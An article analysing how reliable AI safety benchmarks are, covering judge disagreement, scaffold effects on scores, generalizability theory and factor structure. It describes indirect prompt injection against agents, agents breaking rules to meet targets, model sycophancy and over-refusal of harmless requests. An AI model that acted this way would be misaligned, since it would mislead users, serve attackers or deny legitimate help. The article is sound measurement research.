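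In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models rate the same answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of judges. For requests about violence and other overt harms in English, agreement on whether the answer was safe reached 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, even though the judges gave the same label 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were far more lenient. The judges agreed much more on whether a model had refused a request about violence (0.90), which is easier to see in the text.

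Judges' agreement with human graders also varies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one human annotator on 185 answers, and 0.67 between two judges. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.74 on 80 examples, at least as high as the agreement among its three human annotators. For counselling dialogues, *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of only 0.33 to 0.39, despite raw agreement of 78% to 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges little better than chance on jailbreak attempts, but it tested them only on answers that another judge had flagged as harmful.

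The choice of judge model may matter more than the instructions it receives. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that the choice of model was the largest source of variance in both of their tasks. When judges assessed whether answers were accurate, more detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges were still right 96.5% of the time on average.

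A judge with high average accuracy can still rank models incorrectly if its errors are concentrated on one model. Kappa pools the answers of all models, so it does not show whether the errors fall mostly on one of them.

A judge's errors may be uneven because it favours models from its own family. Zhang's judge graded its own answers along with those of five competitors. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, looked for such favouritism and found no strong pattern. Changing the judge can still change which model ranks first. On *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models anticipate users' needs and is not a safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 graded the same answers. The comparison used only 50 dialogues, so the difference may be partly noise.

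### Why the crossed study found more movement

In the crossed study one model moved across nine positions, whereas in Zhang's main experiment no model moved more than one place from its usual rank. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measure stability. The crossed study's thirteen models form 78 pairs, while Zhang's six form only 15. The distance between a model's best and worst rank also can't shrink as researchers add combinations, while an average tau can rise or fall.

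Khan and Hadfield-Menell also varied the requests, the definition of harm and the threshold, all of which Zhang kept fixed. Several of their models are variants of one another, which makes close scores likely, while Zhang's six come from six different developers. The fall in tau from 0.89 to 0.74 suggests that changing the judge model contributes as well. Neither study varies these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

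The two designs also differ in which causes of a reversal they can rule out.

| Cause | Crossed study | Judge-instruction study |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Open, with one answer per prompt and no margins for the ranks | Partly tested by resampling the prompts, but with one answer per prompt |
| Different weights on several traits | Possible, given the weak agreement on privacy and hate | Possible, given the swing on copyright |
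| Item parameters that differ by family | Open | Open, though wording affected GLM-5 and Sonnet unequally |
| Scores from different regimes | Ruled out, because all models share each combination | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Changed behaviour | Ruled out when only the scorer changes, open when the prompts change | Ruled out, because the judge graded the same answers each time |

Both studies produced a verdict on every answer, as a DIF test requires. But their samples of six and 13 models are too small to show whether a judge scores one developer's models differently from equally safe models by another. Neither study has human labels for the disputed answers, so even a clear reversal would not show which scorer had ranked the models correctly.

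## Changing the answer format and the agent scaffold

Most safety benchmarks test a model on its own, but companies often deploy models inside a scaffold that manages their work. Gringras tested whether safety scores hold when a model runs inside a scaffold (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026). Gringras published the study in February and revised it on 1 October after discovering that some of the records came from the wrong model. Most of the results stood, but Gringras dropped the claim that safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another.

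Six models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) each answered 2,617 questions in four configurations. Of the 62,808 answers, 60,112 remained after the October exclusions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, BBQ, a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse) and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In the sycophancy test, a user describes their background and opinions and then asks a question with lettered answers. The model passes if it avoids the answer that would please the user. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data.

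| Configuration | What happens to each question | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in a single call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

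Gringras decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter to someone deploying a model. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, and both confidence intervals lie entirely within that margin. But the average includes larger effects that cancel out. The multi-agent scaffold lowered BBQ scores by about 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1.

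### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In an invented BBQ-style example, a passage says that Robert and Margaret both applied for a job, and the question is which of them was bad at maths. The options are (A) Robert, (B) Margaret and (C) not enough information, which is the right answer. The scaffold handles the question in three steps.

1. One call to the model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as "What does the passage say about each applicant?" and "Which applicant is likelier to struggle with maths?"
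2. Separate calls, the workers, each answer one of the smaller questions without seeing the original. A worker that has never seen option C may simply name somebody.
3. A last call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and picks a letter.

Gringras traced 150 runs to see which prompts included the answer options. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the 150 first-step prompts (the other questions had none), 8 of the 423 worker prompts, and 75 of the 150 last-step prompts. The final call could therefore still choose C, but by then it had received several confident answers that left that option out. On BBQ questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

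Overall, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Scores fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, but rose by about 8 on the mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which has no lettered options.

If the missing options caused the losses, giving the workers those options should reverse the losses. Gringras tested this with five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

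| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models, and none of it for Llama 4. The repair also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for part of the recovery.

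Map-reduce also produced a rank reversal. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined, DeepSeek led Llama 4 by 7.9 points when the models answered directly and trailed it by 14.3 under map-reduce. Each score is based on about 2,100 questions, so both gaps are far larger than noise, and excluding unreadable answers hardly changes them. But the repair experiment suggests that the reversal is weak evidence of which model is safer. DeepSeek trailed Llama 4 by 42 answers out of 200 under map-reduce, but by only two once the workers could see the options. Few customers attach lettered options to their questions, so this weakness may rarely matter outside a test.

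A scaffold's instructions can also change scores. In a separate test, Gringras sent 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to check for bias. Compared with direct answers, the most forceful chain lowered accuracy by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Most of the loss came from questions that the passage answered, where models more often replied that the answer couldn't be determined. Yet the ranking of the six models barely changed. Only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, which had been 0.7 points apart, swapped places (Kendall's tau = 0.87). The chain mostly widened the existing gaps, because the weakest model lost the most accuracy and the strongest lost the least.

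### The same questions with and without options

The map-reduce result led Gringras to ask how much the multiple-choice format affects safety scores in general. The five models other than Gemini answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Two of the tests, MMLU and a short quiz about how AI models work, measure knowledge rather than safety and served as controls.

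| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Written answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models looked safer when they wrote their own answers, and less knowledgeable on MMLU. The difficulty is that the scorer changed along with the format. A program compared the chosen letter with an answer key, whereas Gemini 3 Flash judged the written answers, using a different rubric for each test. So

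observed gap = change in the answers + change in the scoring,

and the scores alone cannot separate the two parts. Suppose a model is equally sycophantic in both formats, but often writes "there are good arguments on both sides" when it has no options to choose from. A judge that accepts this reply as independent would raise the model's score even though the model was no more willing to disagree with the user.

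*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about the February results, argues that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too. This is evidence against a judge that is lenient about everything, but not against one that is lenient only about sycophancy, because each test had its own rubric. Knowledge questions are also harder when the model has to write an answer without seeing the options, which could hide some leniency on MMLU. The other control has only ten questions, and the 95% interval for its gap runs from −16 to +15 points, so it can't rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

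In October, Gringras acknowledged the difference in scorers and concluded that the gap comes from measurement, not from a difference in underlying safety. The data don't establish that either. A model may be less sycophantic when it isn't shown the flattering answer. One way to test this would be to have people match each written answer to the closest original option, without knowing which model wrote it, and then score both formats with the same key.

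The sycophancy gap also varied between models, from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points with answer options (57.1% to 42.1%) and trailed it by 15 without them (60.0% to 75.0%). Gringras cites this as a case where the format changed the models' ranking. The evidence is weaker than those differences suggest, because with only 70 questions each has a standard error of roughly 8 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. On 500 other multiple-choice sycophancy questions in the main study, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points. GPT-5.2's lead with options may therefore be due to the particular 70 questions used, in which case the format did not reverse the ranking.

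Errors in extracting the chosen letter from an answer can also distort scores. Gringras found a 48-point gap on factual recall between CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so it read the "I" in answers that began "I can determine that" as the chosen option. The bug penalised only the OpenAI framework, whose answers averaged 765 characters, because CrewAI's were usually a single letter. Accepting only letters that matched a real option cut the gap to 15 points. The faulty scores looked plausible, and Gringras caught the error only by reading the raw answers.

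### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but its effects on individual models were among the largest in the study. In February, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reported that the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Both results remained in the October revision.

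| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the scaffold's effect depends on the model. The gap between Opus and Llama 4 shrank by 35.6 points, from 38.0 to 2.4. Opus still finished ahead despite this very large interaction.

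A smaller interaction did reverse the ranking of Opus and GPT-5.2. Opus led by 6.5 points with direct answers and trailed by 13.6 under map-reduce, a swing of 20.1 points. Whether an interaction reverses a ranking depends on how far apart the models were to begin with. The evidence for this reversal is modest, though, because with about 500 questions, the 6.5-point lead is only just over twice its standard error. It would probably not remain significant after correcting for testing all ten pairs.

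Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions the models wrote for their workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases and Llama 4 in 25.8%. When Opus mentioned them, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. A worker told that the user is conservative, for example, may tailor its answer. But a model may also mention politics more often on questions where it would have agreed with the user anyway. Gringras treats the pattern as exploratory.

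### Variance components and the coefficient G

With four benchmarks and four configurations, each model has 16 scores, and it is tempting to average them into one figure for overall safety. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, provides a way to check whether such an average would still rank the models similarly on other benchmarks and scaffolds. It splits each score into parts:

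score = μ + m + s + b + ms + mb + sb + msb.

Here μ is the overall average, and m is how much safer the model is than average. The scaffold raises every model's score by s, and the benchmark raises it by b. The term mb is how much better the model does on one benchmark than expected from m and b, and ms is the same for a scaffold. The last term, msb, covers combinations of all three, along with random error. The variance of each part is called a variance component and written σ².

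As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, only the components that involve the thing being ranked, here the model, can change a ranking. The others are error only for someone who needs the score itself. Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in answers and the scaffold 0.5%, about 33 times less. Those figures are for the benchmark and scaffold components (b and s), which don't involve the model, so they don't affect which model ranks first.

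The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' averages that reflects stable differences between them. With nₛ scaffolds and n_b benchmarks,

G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/nₛ + σ²(mb)/n_b + σ²(msb)/(nₛn_b)].

A G of 1 means new scaffolds and benchmarks would preserve the models' relative positions, and a G of 0 means the averages contain no information about those positions. The components below are approximate. Gringras gives σ²(m), and the other three follow from the published coefficient, a projection and the share of variance due to mb.

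| Component | Size, in units of 0.0001 | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(m), stable differences between models | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| σ²(ms), models react differently to scaffolds | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| σ²(mb), models do well on different benchmarks | 69 | 4 | 17.3 |
| σ²(msb), combinations and random error | 38 | 16 | 2.4 |

The contributions add up to 27.7, so G is 7/27.7, or about 0.25. G is low mainly because different models do well on different benchmarks.

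A decision study uses the same formula to predict G with more scaffolds and benchmarks. With eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the contributions become 7, 0.5, 5.8 and 0.4, and G rises to 0.51. Nearly all the gain comes from the extra benchmarks, since doubling the scaffolds alone would raise G only to 0.27. Reaching 0.70 with eight scaffolds would take about 30 benchmarks, if the estimates are right and the new benchmarks resemble the old ones.

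G also depends on how widely someone wants to generalise. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes a condition as random if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the examples tested, and as fixed if only those examples matter. Treating a condition as fixed means its interaction with the model counts as part of the quantity of interest instead of as error, which raises the coefficient, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) notes for essay prompts. If a company cared only about these four benchmarks, weighted equally, the 17.3 would count as a real difference between models, and G would be about 0.88. The averages may therefore be fairly reliable for these four tests but a poor guide to safety in general.

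### From G = 0.000 to G = 0.251

In February, Gringras reported a G of 0.000 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.752) and concluded that rankings "reverse so completely" across benchmarks that no overall dimension of safety exists. The online dashboard, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), presented complete reversal as the study's key finding.

A G of zero does not mean that rankings reverse, because unrelated rankings can produce it as well as opposed ones. Analysts estimate σ²(m) by taking the variance of the models' averages and subtracting the variance that the interactions would produce on their own. If the averages happen to lie closer together than the interactions alone would make them, the result is negative, and analysts set it to zero. The February estimate was −0.00034. Four rankings also cannot all be reversals of one another, because two rankings that both reverse a third must be identical.

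The February paper also projected that G would stay at zero with up to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, and concluded that more measurement would not help. But if σ²(m) is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of benchmarks, so the projection only repeated the original estimate and left out its uncertainty.

The main example of a reversal was Gemini, which ranked second on BBQ and last on sycophancy, where only 6.0% of its answers were non-sycophantic. Gringras later found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy answers. The October version removed these answers, which left Gemini with no sycophancy scores, so Gringras calculated G from the other five models and obtained 0.251 (interval 0.000 to 0.879). Another method, which keeps Gemini by allowing for missing scores, gave 0.37. Running the October analysis on the original data still gave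 0.00, so the exclusion accounts for the change.

The February description of the method also contained an error. It listed the scaffolds and benchmarks as fixed, which should have produced a much higher coefficient. The October description lists them as random, and the October analysis reproduces the February result on the February data, so the February calculation evidently treated them as random too.

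The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the new estimate does not show that safety rankings are more consistent than Gringras first thought. Each interval includes values at which an average safety score would be useless and values at which it would be fairly reliable. In October, Gringras therefore drew a weaker conclusion, that the data cannot show whether a single safety score is reliable, so nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on one. The February interval already supported only this weaker conclusion.

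The estimate of G is uncertain despite the sixty thousand answers, because G depends on differences between models and the October analysis has only five. Across all configurations, Opus gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four scored between 66.8% and 70.5%. Opus accounts for about three-quarters of the squared differences from the average, and without it the estimate of G would probably fall to around zero. The interval comes from redrawing five models at random, with repeats, 10,000 times, and about a third of such draws leave Opus out. Gringras also built most of the testing software with Opus's help and cannot rule out that this favoured Opus.

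More questions would make each score more precise but would not add any models. Even if we knew the true average safety of five randomly chosen models, the 95% interval for the variance among all such models would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. With 30 models, it would run from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate, provided the models were not closely related.

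## Safety benchmarks that share a label but rank models differently

Gringras's G was low mainly because different models did well on different benchmarks. This is expected when the tests are as different as TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test. Differences in ranking are harder to explain when two benchmarks are supposed to measure the same thing, such as resistance to planted instructions.

### Four benchmarks for agents

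*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user makes a harmful request. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the user makes an innocent request, but an email or web page the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection. In ODCV-Bench, nobody asks for anything harmful, but the agent has a performance target that it can reach more easily by breaking a rule. The table gives the published percentage of unsafe results for seven of the models.

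| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus are among the safest models on AgentHarm but have the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Grok is the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Results on the two prompt-injection benchmarks also conflict, because three models apparently failed against every attack in AgentDojo and resisted every attack in InjecAgent.

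Li, Fung and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which works for more than two rankings. Each model's ranks on the benchmarks are added up. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, and if they disagree, the totals are similar. With m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total.

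For the 11 models with complete results, Li, Fung and colleagues report a W of .10 (p = .94) and describe the rankings as essentially unrelated. But four unrelated rankings would produce a higher W on average. If r̄ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of benchmarks, then

r̄ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

Unrelated rankings have an r̄ of 0 on average, which corresponds to a W of .25 for four benchmarks. A W of .10 gives an r̄ of (0.4 − 1)/3, or −.20. The average correlation among four rankings can't fall below −.33, so these benchmarks disagree fairly strongly. The p-value of about .94 is the probability that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well, which means only about 6% of unrelated sets would agree less.

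The exact value of W depends on how the calculation treats ties. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it provides almost no information about how the models rank. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives .15, or .19 with the standard correction for ties, both still below .25.

### What a score of 1.00 on AgentDojo means

Li, Fung and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo score as one minus "security" and took 1.00 to mean that every attack succeeded. They considered whether the three models had merely reached the top of the scale, and concluded that the vulnerability was real, reasoning that very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. But the same three models followed none of the attacker's instructions in InjecAgent.

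The scale may be reversed. Invariant Labs, a security company whose researchers helped develop AgentDojo, defines security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal, so one minus security is the share of attacks that failed, and a score of 1.00 is perfect. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the version the study appears to have used, is ambiguous. It defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite.

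Results from other evaluations make it likely that the scale is reversed. According to NIST, an agent counts as hijacked only if it completes the malicious task, so a score of 1.00 would mean that Opus obeyed the attacker and completed the task in all 250 trials. In a June 2025 run by Inspect Evals, the default attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8.5% of the time and against GPT-4o 31.4% of the time. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that AgentDojo attacks with a fixed target succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time.

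Some evidence on the other side comes from a different test platform. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks in one domain succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 9.5% to 12.5% of cases, against GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59%, and against GPT-OSS-120B in 31%. Opus's result does not fit a true attack success rate of 100%, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, as in the published AgentDojo ranking. *DTap* attributes GPT-OSS-120B's result to its limited context, which caused it to miss some of the planted text.

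Li, Fung and colleagues found that four of AgentDojo's five settings ranked the models similarly (τ between .76 and .92). This agreement doesn't rule out a reversed scale, since reversing every setting would leave the correlations between them unchanged. Reading a few of Opus's AgentDojo transcripts would show whether the scale is reversed, but the study's released files contain score summaries, not full transcripts.

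If the AgentDojo scores are reversed, Kendall's W rises to .56 with the correction for ties, the average correlation becomes about +0.4, and the agreement is significant (p ≈ .01). GPT-5.4 would then be safer than Grok on all four benchmarks, although Grok failed only once on InjecAgent, which is too few failures to establish a difference there. The rankings would still differ somewhat. Llama 4's attack rate would be 8% on AgentDojo, sixth best of the 12 models, but it is 42% on InjecAgent, the worst by far.

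Until someone checks the direction, the study is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict each other.

### Rankings within and between concepts

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses a much broader set of models, 53 from 31 families. It analyses 48 of the 56 benchmarks, leaving out the four that were sensitive to formatting and another four that barely separated the models. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers said it measured, then compared the model rankings within and between concepts.

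Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, generally ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks with the same safety label, whether refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe content), often did not. Many pairs that shared one of these labels had correlations close to zero, and some had negative correlations.

The researchers also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks with pass-or-fail items, they fitted one IRT model with a single shared trait and another with a separate trait for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two IRT models predicted held-back answers, using the AUC, which is the chance that a fitted model gives a random pass a higher probability of passing than a random failure. Separate traits raised the AUC only slightly, by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032, almost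 three times as much, for pairs of safety benchmarks.

Reasoning benchmarks ranked models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to one another, so agreement among capability benchmarks does not show that their labels are right. These benchmarks may all reflect a general ability that differs between large and small models, and the researchers did not remove its effect. Safety benchmarks could agree weakly partly because no comparable general factor dominates them.

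The clearest separation was between benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests and those that test refusal of harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind usually did badly on the second. Giving the two kinds separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. The gain was 0.021 for two benchmarks that both test refusal of harmful requests.

BBQ is labeled a bias benchmark, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. The difference between the two average correlations was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that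 companies publish with a new model, and an improvement in it may only mean that the model reasons better.

A benchmark's design also affected how it ranked models. Two benchmarks of gender bias agreed less with each other than the gender and race parts of a single benchmark did. A shared scoring method can matter more than a shared concept, but the size of this effect depends on how the researchers group the methods. When they distinguished multiple choice, exact matching and judging by a language model, benchmarks that shared a method or a concept tended to rank models similarly, and a shared method was about twice as strong a predictor.

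The researchers warn against treating weak correlations as evidence of poor construction, because a safety concept may have several parts. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not be correlated. Dropping heart rate because it did not track the other signs would be a mistake. A "bias" benchmark could reasonably combine several behaviors in the same way.

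The labels are another reason for caution, because the researchers grouped benchmarks by short descriptions in the original papers, many of them vague. Only three safety detection benchmarks entered the item-level analysis. One, Civil Comments, covers toxic comments, while another, Aegis, covers unsafe content more generally. Weak agreement between these two may be due more to the breadth of the label than to a problem with either test.

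### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

If one label can cover several properties, the next step is to group by scores instead of labels. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight benchmarks and 192 models. Each model answered each of 5,255 prompts once, and the researchers scored the answers using each benchmark's prescribed method.

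The researchers first fitted the two-parameter IRT model separately to each benchmark, which gave each model eight ability estimates. With so few models per prompt, discrimination estimates can be very unstable. To test this, they split the models in half and selected the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half. Those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%.

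They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores to find the fewest factors that could reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index (CFI) rose from .88 with two factors to .97 with three, passing the usual threshold of .95. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a blog post by the same researchers, says that the three factors explain 77% of the variation "across all the items". This overstates the result, because the percentage refers to the eight ability estimates, not individual answers.

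The last column of the table gives the researchers' names for the factors.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
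| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Text matching | Contextual harm |

Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of .89. Both correlated at about −.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness correlated at .65 with contextual harm but only .01 with truthfulness.

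*BenchMIRT* found a similar division within a single benchmark, WildJailbreak, which contains ordinary and jailbreak-style requests. Its harmful and harmless prompts reflect different abilities, so even an average over one benchmark can combine two traits.

The case for a third factor is weaker than the case for a second. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multi-factor models directly to the individual answers, two factors were best by one statistical criterion (BIC, which penalises extra parameters). Adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth much less. The researchers treat at least two factors as established and use the third to describe the additional structure.

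The factor names are also uncertain. Only two benchmarks define each of the truthfulness and contextual harm factors, so each factor rests largely on a single correlation, .52 for truthfulness and .58 for contextual harm. Do-Not-Answer contains harmful requests, and it isn't obvious why refusing them should correlate with answering truthfully. AdvBench seems to belong with HarmBench.

The scoring column suggests another explanation. All four benchmarks of refusal strictness use language models to score responses, while both benchmarks of contextual harm use text matching. A model that refuses in unusual words might lose points on AdvBench and Health-ORSC but not on HarmBench, and this alone would make the rankings on those first two benchmarks more alike. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not vary the scorer independently of the prompts, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

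### Tests with 25 prompts

The same IRT estimates can shorten a benchmark, because most prompts reveal little about any particular model. The information that an item provides about a model with trait level θ is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 when the model has an even chance. If the model is two units above the item's difficulty, P is 0.98 and the information falls to 0.07. A prompt that a model almost certainly passes is therefore hardly worth asking.

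Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 prompts for each factor and tested them on models they had not used to make the selection. The short tests ranked those models much as the full set did, with correlations of .94 for refusal strictness, .83 for truthfulness and .89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 prompts did nearly as well for refusal strictness (.90) and contextual harm (.87) but worse for truthfulness (.67).

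An adaptive test chooses each prompt according to the model's earlier answers. About ten prompts reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of .92 to .94, using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. With 50 prompts, however, random selection estimated the full score at least as accurately as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

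These correlations are high enough for checking a model during training but not for deciding between close competitors. If the models' abilities follow a normal curve, a Spearman correlation of .94 means roughly one pair in ten is in the wrong order, and .83 means nearly one in five. A short test also inherits every fault of the full benchmark, including a poor scorer. Developers would also need to recalibrate the prompts for future models.

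Shortening also works poorly when the full score combines tests that reward opposite behavior. In the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the scores partly cancel out, and 25 adaptive prompts recovered the average's ranking with a correlation of only .79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised the correlation to .96, but the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety. A model that refused everything would get the highest possible score, so the reversed average is a worse guide for choosing an assistant, even though its ranking is easier to recover.

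### Different properties or poor measurement

The strong negative correlations favour the view that some of these benchmarks measure different real properties, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero but does not systematically make it negative. It is also easy to understand why a model that refuses more harmful requests would refuse more harmless ones, and both large studies found this trade-off. The agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench further supports this view, because it shows that separately built benchmarks can rank models alike when they reward the same behaviour. If two benchmarks measure different properties, a change in model order between them would be correct, as it was for the two invented models, one of which led on open requests and the other on disguised ones.

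When benchmarks reward the same behaviour but rank models differently, poor measurement is a serious possible explanation. AdvBench and HarmBench both reward refusal of harmful requests but use different scorers, and BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning more than bias. Even the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones could be partly a measurement artefact. A judge that misclassifies one developer's cautious answers as refusals would raise that developer's scores on harmful requests and lower them on harmless ones.

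Repeated runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The rough calculation for privacy prompts was one case of a general rule. If two benchmarks have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ (the shares of their variance that are not random error), the correlation that we should expect to observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂).

Some of the scores are noisy. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues resent the same prompts to the same model services, the typical service received a different score on 25% of TruthfulQA items but only 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, even with randomness in the models' word choice turned off. If a correlation between benchmarks stayed low after correction for reliability, it would need an explanation other than noise.

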